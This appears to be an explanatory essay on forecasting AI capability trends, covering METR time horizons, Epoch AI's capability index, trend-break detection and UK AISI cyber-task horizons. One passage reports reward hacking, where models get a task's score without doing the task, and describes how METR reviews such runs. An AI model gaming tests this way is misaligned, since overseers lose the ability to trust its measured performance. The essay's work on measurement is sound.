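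The index score is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the horizon doubles every five points, that interval alone widens the forecast from 4.9 hours to a range of 3.5 to 9 hours.

### Correcting for Claude's strength in software

METR's tasks are mostly about software, whereas the ECI also includes mathematics, science and other subjects. Models that are unusually good at software should therefore have longer time horizons than their ECI scores imply. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were stronger in software and weaker in mathematics than their general ECI scores implied. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general ECI in that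 subject.

The comparison relies on domain-specific indices, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates the model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The method forces all subjects to rise at the same overall pace, so it can't show whether AI is improving faster at software than at mathematics. It can still show that one developer's models are consistently ahead in a subject.

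Earlier Claude models give a rough estimate of how much this advantage lengthens the time horizon. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 2.1 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's, at 12 hours compared with about 6. Its ECI is 1.7 points higher, which accounts for a factor of 1.3 if the horizon doubles every five points, leaving a factor of 1.6 that the ECI difference doesn't explain.

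The geometric mean of 2.1 and 1.6 is about 1.8. To forecast Claude Opus 4.7, which has an ECI of 155.9, we can start from GPT-5.2's 6 hours at 153.3:

6 × 2^(2.6/5) = 8.6 hours, before the correction
8.6 × 1.8 = 15.5 hours, after it

This is almost the same as Barry's revised forecast of 15.4 hours. Both calculations rely on the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

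The factor of 1.8 also depends on which models we compare. Comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 gives only about 1.3. With so few pairs, a forecaster should use partial pooling to shrink the factor towards 1 (no developer effect). Moving it halfway on the logarithmic scale gives a factor of 1.34 and a forecast of 11.5 hours.

Another option is to fit the line to the software index from the start. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5.1 is two points below GPT-6 Astra on the general ECI but three points above it on the software index. A line fitted to the general scores would put Astra's horizon at about 1.3 times Fable's, while one fitted to the software scores would put Fable's at 1.5 times Astra's. Because this option uses the target model's own software results, the forecast would change if the next Claude model lost its advantage. But a software index can rest on as few as two benchmarks,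 which makes it noisier. A forecaster who uses it shouldn't also multiply by 1.8, because the score already includes most of the advantage.

Barry's line needs neither correction if it is fitted only to Claude models. Any constant software advantage raises all their horizons by the same factor, and the fit absorbs that factor into a. However, this leaves fewer source models.

A four-skill version of the ECI, also from 2026, gives each model separate scores for abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark has a weight for every skill, so a model can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. The agentic score seems like the natural one for predicting time horizons.

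But four scores per model are hard to estimate when only 6 per cent of model-benchmark pairs have results. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills. This version therefore uses a prior under which each release in a model line is likely to be better than the last, with more improvement after a longer gap. It also assumes, for example, that human experts do at least as well as skilled non-experts. These priors make the results more stable, but they reintroduce the risk of counting the trend twice, which Epoch AI's flat prior avoids.

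### How far METR's own figures can move

A forecast can also miss because the measurement changes. METR corrected its horizons on 3 March 2026, and the mistake did concern regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted coefficient small. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which Barry wrote as a consultant, sets out what happened. For each model, METR meant to find the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most probable. It had in fact been maximising

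C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. This is mathematically the same as giving β a normal prior centred on zero. A β of zero would mean that models do as well on long tasks as on short ones, which nobody believes, and the prior pulled every curve a little in that direction. Strong models succeed on most of the tasks, so a flatter curve through their results takes longer to fall to 50 per cent. The mistake had therefore lengthened their horizons, by up to a quarter. METR now sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

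A prior on the slope β can still help if it has a sensible centre. METR tried pulling each model's β towards the average of all models, and tested the result on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fit. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and were best when every model had the same β (complete pooling). Separate slopes did worse because one model's results on about 230 tasks are too few to estimate its slope well.

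The choice makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original result, with the mistaken penalty | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| Same β for all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

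The last row leaves out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

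METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured human completion times. For the other 26, METR relies on estimates. When it compared estimates with measured times on other tasks, about 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR estimates this effect at around 30 per cent, but can't rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent.

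Failures on easy tasks distort the curve as well. When METR pretended that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better than the real ones. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A single curve has to fit both short and long tasks, so with no failures on the short ones it could drop more steeply on the long ones. Uncertainty about the curve also weakens the one clear test of Barry's Mythos forecast, because other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. That is more than the difference between the 3.1 hours that METR measured and the 5.5 that he predicted.

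METR also has to decide what counts as a success. Models sometimes get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles their scores. If a model passes half of its 12-hour tasks and reviewers reject a fifth of those passes, its success rate on those tasks falls to 40 per cent. If β is 0.7, roughly what Barry's pairs of forecasts imply, and the log-odds of success fall by the same amount at every task length, the model's time horizon drops from 12 hours to 6.7.

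Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, based on the larger set of tasks METR introduced in November 2026. Horizons as long as Barry predicted for Mythos are therefore measurable, but a fair test of his line would also need the older Claude models' results on the new tasks.

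Even a correct forecast of METR's time horizon may be a poor guide to how AI performs on other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can handle. Its evidence includes OpenAI's data on internal work, where the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's newest tests also support this argument. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

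### Inferring the length of tasks from the models

BRIDGE, a method from a group mostly based in Montreal, reaches a time horizon by another route. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, start from models' results on single tasks and estimate how difficult each task is:

probability of success = σ(a[θ − b])

The formula has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with θ for the model's ability, b for the task's difficulty and a for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The second step links difficulty to human time, using the 170 tasks in METR's original set:

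ln(human time) = c + d × b

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 3 should take 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes. A model with an ability of 3 has a 50% chance of completing such a task, so its time horizon is about 115 minutes.

The line is now fitted to 170 tasks instead of a handful of models, which makes its slope much easier to estimate. Forecasters can also use benchmarks for which nobody has timed people. On Cybench, where the real times are known, 92 per cent of the predicted times were between half and twice the first human team's time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had only descriptions of the tasks to go on, consistently guessed too high. The method also works well with missing data. After Liu and colleagues removed half of the results, the models' estimated abilities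 still had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original estimates.

BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, the reverse of Epoch AI's order. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of benchmarks. They estimate that the best model had a time horizon of about two hours, though METR had measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

Much of that gap may be a statistical effect. BRIDGE predicts a task's length from its difficulty, while METR's curve predicts success, and so in effect difficulty, from length. The two fitted lines differ unless length and difficulty are perfectly correlated, because each prediction is pulled towards the average. The R² between difficulty and log human time is 0.81, so on a logarithmic scale a BRIDGE horizon should be about 81 per cent as far from the average task length as METR's. If the average task takes 10 minutes, a METR horizon of 4.8 hours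 corresponds to about 2.5 hours in BRIDGE. To predict METR's next figure, a forecaster should therefore fit a line that predicts difficulty from length.

Even with BRIDGE, results on a task that no model has solved show only that it is hard, not how hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench test. Older models provide the least information about the longest tasks, which matter most for the next model's horizon.

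## How reasoning models changed the trend after September 2024

A forecast looking a year or more ahead depends far more on the growth rate than on any single measurement. Kwa and colleagues show this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, they reach one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, but making the doubling time twice as long delays it by another 4.8 years.

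A prior built on older models can therefore go badly wrong after a trend break, a date from which the growth rate differs from before. Take a forecaster in March 2025 who wants to predict the horizon of the best Claude model a year later. Her latest source model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025 and had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so her forecast for it would have been

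1 hour × 2^(346 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3 hours |
| 104 days | 2024 only | 10 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to January 2026 | 15 hours |

After correcting its statistical mistake, METR measured about 12 hours. The interval around that figure is very wide, but its lower end is 5 hours, so the forecast of 3 hours was too low even allowing for measurement error.

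METR published the 89-day rate in January 2026, and it depends on models that didn't exist in March 2025. The 104-day rate was already available in March 2025, in Kwa and colleagues' original paper, but they had little confidence in it. Only six of their models dated from 2024 or 2025. They found the gap between these models and the long-run trend hard to distinguish from noise, although it remained when they changed their method, for example by giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. In an early version of the analysis, without the shortest tasks, horizons doubled about every six months over 2023 and 2024 but about every three months over 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from so little data would not be robust, and collected results for older models to get a longer trend.

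The paper's main forecast put the one-month horizon in late 2029. A second forecast, which assumed the recent trend would continue, gave a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028. A forecaster who read the whole paper would have known that a break in the trend was possible.

### Comparing straight and broken lines

By April 2026 there was enough data to test for a break properly. Epoch AI looked at four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were built from straight lines: one line through all the models, two lines with one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a line that could bend once. The other five get steeper over time, and the most extreme of them goes to infinity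 at a finite date.

Epoch AI compared the curves with a backtest. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured how far the curve missed the models of the next six months. It repeated the test, adding one model to the fit each time, until it ran out of data. It scored each curve by its root mean square error. For example, a curve that misses three later models by 1, 2 and 4 points has an error of √((1 + 4 + 16)/3), or about 2.6 points.

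Epoch AI also checked whether its choice of data affected its results. A period with many releases can look like a period of fast progress, so one version replaced the separate releases with a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. Another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same. Epoch AI also left out one observation at a time to see whether the top-ranked curve in each comparison changed.

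Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on single measures, so the study shows an acceleration but not its exact size or shape.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. It also points out that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so a break would be hard to detect even if there was one.

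The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning needs these checks to reward successful attempts. Forecasts for work that is hard to check, such as writing or giving advice, should therefore put some weight on the older, slower trend.

Drawing two separate lines also relies on hindsight. No forecaster in 2024 could know that reasoning models would need their own line and that some other new development that year would not. Epoch AI itself calls the division imperfect, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

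### A jump and a steeper slope

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines to newer ECI scores. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year.

When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. By early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the reasoning line had reached 165.3, while the non-reasoning line, extended to the same date, gives 145.2. Less than a quarter of that 20-point difference comes from the initial jump, and the rest comes from the steeper slope. A forecast that included the jump but kept the old growth rate would have predicted a record of about 150, which GPT-5 had reached a year earlier.

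The figure of 6 points a year combines two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points more almost a year later. Over the following year, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points. GPT-4 was about three points above the fitted line when it came out, which helps explain why nothing beat it for so long. Starting with a model so far above the line also makes the old trend look slower.

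So the ECI may have begun to speed up before reasoning models arrived, and the ratio of 14 to 6 probably overstates their effect. The forecaster's error would also have been smaller over a shorter period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, extrapolated from the data available in September 2024 and found that the forecast only slightly underestimated the next year's models. All the record-setting models that year were reasoning models.

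### Finding the date of a break

If nobody knows when the trend changed, the data can be used to estimate the date. The usual formula is a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the breakpoint, the date when the trend changes. The last term is zero before T, so scores rise at a rate of b until then and b + c afterward. A computer tries many values of T, fits a, b and c for each, and keeps the T that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

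A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero turns it into a straight line. To decide whether the bend is worth having, Epoch AI's April study used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted parameters, and the fit with the lower BIC is preferred. With 20 models, the two extra parameters c and T add 2 × ln 20, or 6.0, to the BIC. If the bend reduces the sum of squared errors from 60 to 30, the first term falls by 13.9, so the fit with the bend has the lower BIC. If the bend only reduces the sum to 50, the first term falls by 3.6, and the straight line has the lower BIC.

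The type of line fitted to the scores can affect the estimated date of the change. Epoch AI's two lines don't have to meet, so they allow for a jump in scores in September 2024. A single bent line has to steepen earlier to reach the same higher scores without a jump. Epoch AI's reasoning line, if extended backwards, crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bent line could therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

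This may be why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates the break to April 2024. The other possible reason is that non-reasoning models actually began improving faster that spring. The paper found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after the break as before, just under the threshold of 2 it had set for declaring an acceleration.

### How soon a forecaster could notice

The researchers also tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. History contains too few breaks in the trend for such a test, so they simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They generated benchmark scores for these models and added noise. The method used only these scores to estimate capabilities, then fit a line with one bend to the leading models and compared the slopes before and after the bend.

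With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect. Noise mattered much more, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method detected an acceleration 27 per cent sooner when all developers accelerated together than when only a quarter of the models did.

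The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the probability is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23 per cent

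This is a reason to look more closely and widen the forecast, but not to switch to the new slope. The simulations may also be too easy, since they assume a sudden break. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual, which would require different methods.

### The slope ratio for a single developer

The same ratio, the slope after a break divided by the slope before it, can be calculated for a single company. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic had estimated a ratio of 1.7.

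A ratio is useful when the index is private, because shifting or stretching a scale has no effect on the ratio of two slopes. The ratio does depend heavily on which models come first and last. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough calculation for Claude:

| Period | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | 13.3 |
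| September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 22.4 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | Claude Opus 5, 161.6 | 18.0 |

The ratio is 1.7 if the series ends with Claude Fable 5 and 1.4 if it ends with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released six weeks later. A line fitted to every model depends less on the last one, but METR's interval still ranges from a moderate acceleration to almost a tripling.

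### Several curves fit the same data

Forecasters who accept that progress has accelerated still have to decide what to expect next. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss re-analysed METR's task results with a Bayesian model that estimates both each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time; a quadratic, which makes the doubling time shrink; a power law, which can speed up or slow down but sped up in this analysis; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

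All four fitted METR's data about equally well, but they lead to very different futures.

| Curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for a horizon of one month and more than two and a half years apart for a horizon of 125 years. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, but his estimate of that date was the same after seeing the data as before. As he acknowledges, his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times for the tasks as exact.

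A commenter from METR replied that the organisation has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected most of these curves to fit the whole period poorly. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the data. The curves still fitted about equally well, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely. He didn't try a line with a break in it because each fit took a long time to run.

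Moss's result is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's. His main dataset begins at about the time of the kink, so it can't show whether growth changed there. He also tested how well a curve predicts a missing result when fitted to the others, including later ones. Epoch AI hid everything after a certain date, which is a harder test and closer to what forecasters do. The choice among Moss's accelerating curves makes little difference when forecasting the next model, but matters more than the data when forecasting several years ahead. Forecasters then have to choose a curve largely on their prior beliefs about what drives progress.

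Moss's other criticism affects the level of the horizons more than the trend. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Suppose a model solves a typical one-hour task 80 per cent of the time, an easier one 97 per cent and a harder one 33 per cent. Its average is only 70 per cent, because the harder task lowers it more than the easier one raises it. Moss concluded from this that METR's horizons at 80 per cent success were about ten times too long. Commenters who work with METR disagreed, arguing that its curves already include most of this effect. One of them had built his own Bayesian model, which gave horizons twice as long as METR's. Moss calculated that using the average instead of the typical task delays the one-month horizon at 80 per cent success by 11 to 20 months.

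### Whether the acceleration is in the measurements

The acceleration seems more convincing because it appears in several measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a similar speed-up in METR's results as partial support for its own finding. METR's doubling time also seemed to drop in 2024, from about seven months to four. But measures can agree because they share a flaw. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses FrontierMath, which is also part of the ECI, and the ECI and METR's tasks both lean towards subjects that developers have trained for. If developers were teaching their models to do well on this sort of test, all three measures would rise together, while performance on other work would improve less.

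Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can also make AI progress look faster than it is. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days on their own tasks. They traced the difference to annotators who underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the horizons of weaker, older models too short and the later growth too steep.

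METR's own tasks may have a related problem. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so models should cross this range unusually fast. According to Kwa and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons between 5 and 30 minutes, and o1 reached 39 minutes at the end of 2024. So the models used to calculate the 104-day rate were crossing the range where growth looks too fast.

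The flat stretch may have exaggerated the first signs of acceleration, but it can't explain the growth that followed. If it were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once models' horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, horizons doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Specialised training would have affected the later models too, so their continued growth doesn't rule it out.

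### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-off gain

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought the faster growth might come from reinforcement learning that trained models to carry out long series of actions. They thought developers might keep finding improvements, perhaps faster than before, since this training may lengthen time horizons more efficiently than pretraining does. Growth would slow again if developers had already made the easiest improvements, but Kwa and colleagues considered faster growth more likely.

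The ECI record rose at just under 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A one-time gain would instead have lifted the record and then left it rising at the old rate.

A gain spread over several years is harder to rule out, because it looks like a lasting change until it ends. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training, so developers could increase it quickly for a while, but it can't keep growing faster than total training. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow progress somewhat and the automation of AI research to speed it up. We can't tell from the record which effect will be larger next year. Forecasters should therefore assign some probability to a return to a slower rate, even though two years of data show no sign of it.

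### Looking for a second break in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The two models took the top two places on the ECI. Their scores would be evidence of another break in the trend only if they were clearly above what the existing trend predicts.

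Epoch AI's September trend line gives 168.2 for 17 November, with a 90 per cent interval from 164.6 to 174.3. The interval is wide because the line was fitted to records up to June and extrapolated five months beyond them. A score of 174 would be almost six points above the line but just inside the interval. Two models with that score would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because overestimating the difficulty of a shared benchmark would raise both scores.

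The scale has also changed since September. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November on the switch to the Bayesian version of the index, which is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. Scores from before and after the switch can't simply go on the same chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still have fixed scores of 130 and 150, but nothing fixes the scale above 150, where all the recent records are. If the new method stretched distances there by 10 per cent, a model on the September trend line would move from 168.2 to 170.0 without being any better. Reaching 174 this way would take a stretch of about a third, which seems a lot for a change in statistical method. A smaller stretch combined with ordinary luck could also produce that score.

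Comparing each model with the same company's previous one avoids this problem but creates others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 per cent on that test. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, up from 56.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

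Converting these gains into ECI points requires each benchmark's slope. The slopes for WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21) suggest how much slopes can vary.

| New model | Gain in log-odds | Gain in ECI points, slope 0.21 | Gain in ECI points, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.46 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.59 | 2.8 | 7.4 |

At 14 points a year, the record should rise by about 3 points in the 75 days between the two Astra models. The steeper slope also gives roughly 3 points, and the shallower one gives about twice as much. Companies tend to publish flattering results, so the true gains are probably closer to the lower figure.

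A proper test would recalculate every model's score with the new method, fit a line to the records up to June 2026, and check whether several later models exceed it. In the simulations, even a doubling took two to three months to detect. If the trend changed in September, November was about the earliest anyone could have noticed, and there would still have been a good chance of a false alarm then.

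### Choosing how far back to look

Since nobody can be sure whether the trend has just changed, a forecaster has to choose how many past models to use. A growth rate estimated only from recent models adjusts quickly to a change, but it is noisy. Including older models makes the estimate steadier, but it will be wrong if the trend has changed.

There were 13 ECI records in the 21 months since September 2024, and they scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The table shows the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in points per year, if records continue to arrive evenly and with the same scatter. The last column assumes that the true rate rose from 14 to 21 points a year six months ago.

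| Period used | Records | Typical error, no break | Typical error, break six months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 21 months | 13 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

The longest period is about five times as accurate as the shortest if there is no break in the trend, but clearly the worst if there is one. To keep the average squared error small, a forecaster should switch from 21 months to 6 once she thinks the probability of such a break is above about 30 per cent. The ECI has had one clear break in the three and a half years since GPT-4, which suggests a probability of about 14 per cent for any given six months. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but it favours the longer period unless there is specific evidence of a change. It does not support using data from before September 2024, because the evidence for a break there is strong.

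She can make a forecast from each trend, weight the forecasts, and adjust the weights as results arrive, as with the robust mixture for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that in March 2025 she had given a weight of 75 per cent to METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days and 25 per cent to the 104-day doubling time, and that measured horizons typically fall within a factor of 1.5 of the correct trend. If both trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the results from three later record holders would have changed the weights as follows.

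| Model | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | Measured | Weight on the 104-day rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.8 hours | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 9.9 hours | 12 hours | over 99% |

GPT-5 hardly changes the weights because its horizon is about halfway between the two forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after the first forecast, makes the faster rate more likely than the slower one, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaves the slower rate with almost no weight. The real evidence built up more slowly than this, because the calculation treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as exact. If METR's figure for it was too low, every later model would seem to support faster growth.

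Until the weights on the two trends settle, the mixture has two peaks. In March 2025, it would have put most of the probability for February 2026 near a time horizon of 3 hours and a smaller part near 10. Averaging the two forecasts would hide these peaks and give 4 or 5 hours, which neither trend predicts. The smaller peak matters, for example, to a developer that needs extra safeguards for models with horizons above 8 hours.

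The weights matter less when the latest source model is recent. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 73 days before Claude Opus 4.6 and had a time horizon of 4.8 hours. Projecting from that figure gives 6.1 hours for Opus 4.6 at the slow rate and 7.8 at the fast one, both well below the 12 hours that METR measured. Over such a short period, the growth rate contributes less to the error than the difference between one model and the next.

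## Cyber skills, and how far open-weight models trail the leaders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, much as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends.

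Both models are closed, so people can use them only through their developers, who can watch for misuse and cut users off. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. People who defend computer systems therefore also want a forecast of when open-weight models will match today's closed models.

### How UK AISI measures cyber tasks

The trend comes from a suite of self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Human experts were timed doing over a third of the tasks, and UK AISI uses expert estimates of how long the rest would take. The longest task takes 12 hours.

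UK AISI reports the horizon at 80 per cent reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a curve like METR's, this horizon is related to the more usual one by

80% horizon = 50% horizon × e^(−1.39/β)

With β at 0.7, the 80 per cent horizon is about a seventh as long as the 50 per cent horizon. If β is the same for every model, both horizons have the same doubling time. UK AISI's November 2025 estimates are consistent with this, at 8 months for both.

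Each attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what models can do, especially recent ones, which gain most from longer attempts. In a separate study by Lyptus Research, for example, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it got ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The Lyptus study found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

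### What each doubling time predicted

We can roughly forecast the April models by starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, and applying each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | 29 minutes | Early 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 40 minutes | 43 minutes | Around August 2027 |

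The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once UK AISI removed the token cap.

With β at 0.7, a model with an 80 per cent horizon of 40 minutes should still solve about 41 per cent of eight-hour tasks, which gives it about a 1 in 200 chance of solving all six. But Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time. If the leader's horizon was four times as long as Sonnet 4.5's, the faster trend predicts a horizon of 2.7 hours for Mythos, and the chance of solving all six rises to about 1 in 13. The six tasks are therefore good evidence that Mythos beat the trend, but they give only a poor estimate of the margin.

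Choosing a doubling time of 8 months or 4.7 months changed the forecast for Mythos by only 13 minutes. UK AISI had also checked that its February estimate didn't depend on any one model. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which imply forecasts of 38 to 46 minutes for Mythos. That range doesn't account for how far the next model may fall from the trend line, so a forecaster who used it as a prediction interval would have been badly overconfident.

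### One jump or a faster trend

In May, UK AISI was unsure whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. They came out 16 days apart, too close together to show much about the slope after April. Their success rates on the longest tasks were close to 100 per cent, and without harder tasks nobody can tell at what task length they would begin to fail. UK AISI has few human completion times for those six tasks, and a larger sample might have included long tasks that are harder for models.

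Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made a separate estimate by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a variant of its single-subject indices. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 7-month lead means a horizon 2.8 times as long as expected. The Mythos figure is for the April version, and the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5.

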